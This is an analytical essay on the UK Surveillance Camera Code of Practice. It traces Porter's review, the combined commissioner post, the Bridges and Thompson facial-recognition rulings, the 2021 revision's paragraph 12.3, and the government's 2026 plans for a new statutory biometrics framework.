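Porter had already asked for stronger tools. He began reviewing the code in March 2015, held workshops and private discussions, and ran an online survey that almost 500 people and organisations answered. About 70 per cent of respondents thought the code was an effective way to regulate cameras, but 80 per cent wanted the commissioner to have enforcement powers. Anyone interested in CCTV could take part, so the figures do not represent the public. He published a draft of the review, with nine recommendations, in February 2016.

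The most important proposal was to make every relevant authority publish details of its systems, camera numbers, impact assessments, self-assessments, certificates and the results of its yearly reviews. If too few complied, the government would consider letting the commissioner issue 90-day transparency notices. An authority that still failed to publish, or to show that its systems met the required standards, would have to pay for an independent inspection. The inspectors' findings would become public, and the authority would have to correct any defects.

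This would have fixed much of the weakness in the later surveys, because outsiders could have checked an authority's claims against its documents. But Porter weakened his own case by writing in the same review that the lack of powers had not affected his role. In his 2018/19 report he said he did not seek powers of sanction or enforcement.

He also wanted the list of relevant authorities to include every publicly funded body, and any other body with human rights duties or covert surveillance powers that used overt cameras in public places. He called it "absolute nonsense" that the smallest parish council had a duty under the code while operators of huge and intrusive systems did not. His other recommendations included merging the code with the Information Commissioner's separate CCTV code, because having two codes confused operators.

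The Home Office does not appear to have published a formal reply. Porter reported that the government had told him the Data Protection Act 2018 gave enough reassurance about cameras in places such as hospitals. He disagreed, arguing that a law on handling data does not determine whether the surveillance is justified. Ministers were partly right, since hospitals already answered to the Information Commissioner, who nevertheless did not hold them to the published reviews that the code expects from councils. The Home Office promised in its 2018 biometrics strategy to update the code, and Porter called progress "glacial". When it revised the code in 2021, the Home Office told Sampson that it would not reconsider the list.

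Sampson wrote that year that, as far as he had been advised, the review and consultation promised for 2015 "did not take place", but he cited Porter's review in the same document. These are consistent if Porter's review was only the commissioner's advice, and the government never carried out its own review or the statutory consultation that was to follow.

### One commissioner for cameras and biometrics

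Porter left in December 2020, and for three months there was no commissioner. Some work stopped because Home Office staff could not do it without one. On 1 March 2021 the Home Secretary appointed Sampson as both Surveillance Camera Commissioner and Biometrics Commissioner. The Biometrics Commissioner oversees how the police keep and use DNA and fingerprints.

In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *How many commissioners does it take* (2021), Sampson argued that one person could take a more consistent approach. Facial recognition was the best example, because it uses a camera to take a biometric measurement. Porter had noted in 2016 that it was unclear which regulator was responsible for police use of it. Professional Security's *Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner* accepted that the two fields had come together, but pointed out that the original decision to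 separate the posts implied a case for keeping them separate.

Sampson described his camera functions as advisory, in contrast to the "judicial" functions of the biometrics post. Much of the camera work, such as CCTV in taxis or on housing estates, had little to do with biometrics. Porter had considered a merger with the Biometrics Commissioner, but thought it more reasonable to move the camera post into the office of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees covert surveillance. That office had inspectors and lawyers, and councils and police sometimes used the same cameras both openly and covertly. He recognised the drawback that people might conclude all public cameras were secret.

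Porter's option would have addressed the weakness his surveys exposed, because inspectors could have checked what authorities reported. Sampson's appointment in 2021 came with no inspectors, and the two sets of functions remained separate under the 2012 Act. He had a combined budget of £607,000, which he considered far too small, and he could still only advise on cameras.

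## The Bridges judgment, the 2021 revision and the plan to replace the code

Under the 2013 code, each police force decided whose faces it could search for and where. South Wales Police led the national trials of live facial recognition and used it about 50 times at large public events between May 2017 and April 2019. A Cardiff resident took the force to court, and the judges had to decide whether the code and the force's own policies set clear enough limits.

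### Two courts on the same code

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner supported by Liberty, believed that South Wales Police cameras had scanned his face twice, in a Cardiff shopping street on 21 December 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition on 27 March 2018. The force deletes unmatched faces immediately and could not check, so it accepted his account. According to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the three watchlists for the first deployment had 919 entries and included every person suspected of a crime in the force's area. The software suggested ten matches, two of them wrong, and the police made two arrests. The force may have scanned around 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018.

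Bridges relied on data protection law, the public sector equality duty and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 allows the state to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". The rules need not be in an Act of Parliament, but they must be accessible to the public and limit officials' discretion enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. A code or a police force's published policy can therefore count as law for this purpose.

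The Divisional Court dismissed the claim in September 2019. It found that the Data Protection Act 2018, codes of practice including the surveillance camera code, and the force's own policies together formed a sufficient legal framework. Tony Porter, then the commissioner, had intervened in the case, and the judges agreed with him that the code took "a full system approach" to regulating cameras. They also held that each part of the framework provided "legally enforceable standards", which is a poor description of the code because nobody is liable merely for failing to follow it.

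On 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the framework was insufficient. It did not make clear who could go on a watchlist, and it seemed to set no criteria for where the police could use the cameras. One of the force's documents allowed watchlists to include "other persons where intelligence is required", which the judges thought could cover anyone of interest to the police. The force had also breached the public sector equality duty, because it had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Bridges lost on proportionality because the judges considered the effect on him negligible.

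The judges noted that the code already dealt with facial recognition, in its paragraph on validation and human intervention, and reasoned that it could also deal with watchlists and locations. They did not hold that the code had to change, and each force could instead set those rules in its own published policies. But they thought some consistency between forces would be prudent, and suggested that the Home Secretary might amend the code to achieve it.

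Porter's barrister argued on appeal that the case concerned one force's deployments and that local policies could supply the necessary law, and the court accepted this. The argument was sound, but it allowed the Home Office to respond to the judgment without writing national rules on watchlists.

Porter's March 2019 guidance to police had the same gap as the code. It discussed the images on watchlists, but did not tell forces what their policies should say about who could be on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras. The judges called these "the two critical defects in the current legal framework". In late 2020, shortly before he left, Porter issued new guidance, *Facing the camera*. The 2012 Act obliges forces to have regard to the code, but not to the commissioner's separate guidance.

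### Paragraph 12.3

The Home Office responded to the judgment by adding paragraph 12.3 to the code under principle 12, which covers reference databases. Its *Amended Surveillance Camera Code of Practice* (2021) went before Parliament in November 2021 and came into force on 12 January 2022. Paragraph 12.3 has four parts and applies to chief police officers who use live facial recognition to find people on a watchlist.

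| What chief officers should do | Connection with the judgment | What the paragraph leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the categories of people on watchlists, and the criteria for when and where to use the cameras | The court found both unclear | Which categories and places are acceptable |
| Delete biometric data instantly, or nearly so, if it produces no alert | The court called this crucial | How long to keep the data behind an alert |
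| Have regard to the public sector equality duty, including any adverse effect of the algorithm on protected groups | The force had breached the duty | How to test the software, and what difference in error rates is acceptable |
| Set up an authorisation process with criteria for the officers who use it | The court thought individual officers had too much discretion | How senior the authorising officer must be |

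The first part requires forces to publish their rules but barely limits what the rules can be. A force could publish the category the Court of Appeal rejected, "other persons where intelligence is required", and still satisfy the paragraph. The only limit is that the force should have regard to the need for "a lawful policing purpose", which is close to the test the court had found inadequate on its own. The force would probably lose if someone sued, because the judgment binds it whatever the code contains, but a chief officer would not learn that from the code alone.

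The provision on deletion is also weaker than the judgment. The judges wanted it made clear that automatic deletion is *required* for an adequate legal framework. Paragraph 12.3 uses "should", and a force may depart from it for clear reasons. Paragraph 12.3 would not cover a council that used live facial recognition. The council would be subject only to the general provisions on facial recognition and databases, which the Home Office carried over from 2013.

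The Home Office told Parliament in its *Explanatory memorandum to the Surveillance Code of Practice* (2022) that paragraph 12.3 "references the judgment" and points out that police need to comply with it, but the published paragraph does not name the case.

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, was to provide the missing detail. The memorandum summarised the College's draft guidance, which listed acceptable watchlist categories: people wanted by the courts, suspects, and people whose bail conditions or other restrictions barred them from the location. The draft also required reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody on the watchlist would be at the location. Forces would have to assess the effect on equality continually and oversee the algorithm's accuracy for different groups.

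Paragraph 12.3 lacks limits like these, and the College could set the same ones for every force. But the Home Office left the watchlist categories to the College, which kept the most contested rules out of the one document that Parliament could veto.

### What else changed

The 2021 revision kept the twelve principles almost word for word and moved the paragraph on facial recognition from 3.2.3 to 2.4 without changing its wording. The list of relevant authorities stayed the same, although the Home Office repeated that it might consider adding others as understanding of the code grew. References to the Data Protection Act 2018 replaced those to the 1998 Act, and data protection impact assessments replaced privacy impact assessments.

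The revision made two additions that went beyond updating references. The 2013 code had singled out the right to private life, while the revision also lists freedom of religion, expression and assembly, and protection from discrimination. This matters for cameras at demonstrations, where people may worry more about being identified as protesters than about being seen. Under a new passage in paragraph 2.6, relevant authorities should satisfy themselves that a system "does not produce unacceptable bias" and take particular account of the public sector equality duty. The passage covers all their surveillance camera systems, so it applies this lesson from Bridges to councils as well as police.

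Paragraph 5.1 of the revision states that a relevant authority's published policies "form part of the body of law under which they operate". This matches the Court of Appeal's view of local policies, and it means that a police force writes some of the law that limits its own use of cameras.

The 2013 code made "surveillance by consent" dependent on transparency and accountability. The 2021 revision replaced the phrase with "responsible and legitimate surveillance". Paragraph 5 still requires the operator to inform the community about the surveillance and the reasons for it, but does not mention the community's consent. The Home Office gave no reason for the change in its memorandum, which mentions only a general effort to simplify the text by removing duplication and grouping related themes.

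The deletion changed little in practice, because the 2013 code had given communities no way to refuse surveillance, and the guidance on consulting them remains. But it removed the code's central idea, and the aim of simplifying the code doesn't explain why. The replacement phrase is no shorter, and it means something different, since a system can be responsible and legitimate even if the people it films object to it.

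### The critics and the Home Office's answers

On 28 July 2021 the Home Office wrote to the bodies it had to consult and gave them six weeks to respond. Six bodies replied. Fraser Sampson, by then the commissioner, circulated the draft more widely, advertised the consultation on his web page and forwarded the 36 responses he received, far fewer than the 2013 consultation had drawn. The Home Office reported that most respondents supported the changes, but nine of Sampson's 36 responses came from police and local authority representatives, and the proposal mostly updated references, so there was little to oppose.

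The Home Office's general defence was that the revision recorded legal changes that had already happened and did not change how police and councils could use cameras.

Porter, who had by then joined the facial recognition company Corsight AI, called the draft "bare bones". The Home Office said the code sets out guiding principles and should not duplicate detailed guidance available elsewhere. This is reasonable for technical standards, which change quickly, but less convincing for watchlists, because the Court of Appeal had suggested that the code could make local policies consistent.

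Liberty argued that the draft reflected neither the court's findings nor the dangers of the technology, and wanted a ban. The Home Office replied to such suggestions that bans conflicted with its commitment to "empower the police" to use these technologies while keeping public trust. The judgment supported the Home Office on this point, since by the appeal both sides accepted that the police had the power to use live facial recognition. Liberty had a stronger case that the draft did not reflect the court's findings, as the first and second parts of paragraph 12.3 show.

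The Information Commissioner had supported Bridges's argument in court that the legal framework was weak, and in 2019 had called for a binding statutory code on live facial recognition. The revised code was statutory but still not binding. The Home Office could not have made it binding by redrafting it, because the 2012 Act fixes the code's legal effect, so the change would have needed a new Act.

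Sampson wanted government departments to follow the code. The Home Office treated a suggestion that the government adopt it voluntarily "across its estate" as out of scope and left it out of the text. That was a poor reason, since voluntary adoption needs no amendment and the Home Office had promised in 2013 to encourage it.

The claim that the revision only recorded existing law was broadly correct, but the critics mainly wanted the Home Office to use the code to set limits that the law did not yet contain.

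### The code in a later challenge

A later court case concerned police use of live facial recognition in London. On 23 February 2024 the Metropolitan Police stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer community worker, near London Bridge after the software matched him with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Although officers doubted that he was the man they wanted, they questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. Officers looked at the match, as the code recommends, but the code does not specify what they should do if they doubt it.

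Thompson sued with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. The force settled his claim over the stop and adopted a new policy on 11 September 2024, which he and Carlo then challenged as too vague. Holgate and Farbey (2026) dismissed the challenge in April in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. When they reviewed *Bridges*, they repeated its finding that the code lacked criteria for watchlists and did not specify what local policies should say about locations. Their own decision depended mainly on the force's policy.

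That policy is far more detailed than paragraph 12.3. It allows the cameras at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in certain security operations, and where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person is likely to be. A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across where the police assess the crime rate, or its rate of increase, to be in the top quarter for the local command area. The force finds these areas by dividing London into hexagons with 200-metre sides and scoring each on the number, harm and frequency of crimes. The watchlist for a hotspot may include, among others, people suspected of the types of offence common there, suspects in serious crimes and people wanted by the courts.

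The judges found these rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. A force can therefore meet the standard in Bridges, but the Metropolitan Police did so by writing the missing rules itself, and other forces can write different ones. The judges also noted that neither court in Bridges had thought it necessary for police to have reason to suspect that wanted people would be at the location. The College's 2021 draft was stricter, while under the London policy a high crime rate can be enough.

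The claimants did not challenge the policy's proportionality or bring a claim under the public sector equality duty, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026). Page's *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (2026) observed that, because of this narrow framing, the ruling left significant questions unanswered. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* reported that Thompson was seeking to appeal.

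### From abolition to replacement

By the time of that ruling, one government had tried to abolish the commissioner's post through the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which fell at the 2024 general election, and another was planning to replace the post. The post was vacant from August 2024 until Professor William Webster took it up in November 2025.

Police use of live facial recognition grew during the vacancy. The commissioner's post, which is responsible for encouraging forces to comply with the code, was empty throughout the year from September 2024 to September 2025. The Metropolitan Police recorded 962 arrests resulting from the technology in that period, according to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025). Ten forces in England and Wales had used it by the end of the period.

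The consultation ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. The Home Office maintained that the police could already use facial recognition lawfully, but it now described the legal basis as a "patchwork". It said a Croydon resident who wanted to understand the cameras on the local high street would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, national police guidance, and the local force's policy, legal documents and impact assessments. The Home Office concluded that the framework neither gave the police enough confidence to use the technology on a much larger scale nor consistently reassured the public. One of its aims was to define who can be on a watchlist and when police can use facial recognition, which the 2021 revision had left to others.

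*Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (Webster, 2026) called for "a meaningful regulatory regime", and the government promised one on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposed a statutory framework for law enforcement and other public bodies, although the consultation had suggested covering only law enforcement. A new independent body would take over and expand the existing oversight roles, with powers to "monitor compliance and enforce standards".

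In extreme cases the new body could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The government would consult that body when writing a new code for police, and would write a separate legal code for private companies, including shops. Independent testers would have to check police technologies for bias by age, gender and race. The law would also restrict facial recognition to cases where officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". This revives an idea from the College's 2021 draft but sounds looser, because the draft required reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody on the watchlist *would* be there. The Home Office did not say in its announcement what would happen to the existing code's guidance on ordinary CCTV.

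Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan on 17 November in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He was pleased that the new body would have compliance powers and that the private sector would get a code. He had seen forces use live facial recognition differently, which suggests that local policies and College guidance had not produced the consistency the Court of Appeal wanted. He hoped the new framework would build on the standards in the existing code.

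He also said the government had not yet decided or explained which safeguards would be in the Act and which only in the new code, how anyone would measure necessity and proportionality, or who would judge whether a particular use was acceptable. He asked how the new body would enforce compliance by businesses and whether it would have enough money. The split between Act and code matters because ministers can usually change a code more easily than an Act.

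The government plans to legislate through a Police Reform Bill. It had not introduced the bill when Webster wrote, and does not appear to have done so by early December. On 25 November the Home Affairs Committee announced an investigation into how police forces adopt new technology, including live facial recognition (*New inquiry*, 2026). The 2021 revision and the duty to have regard to it remain in force.
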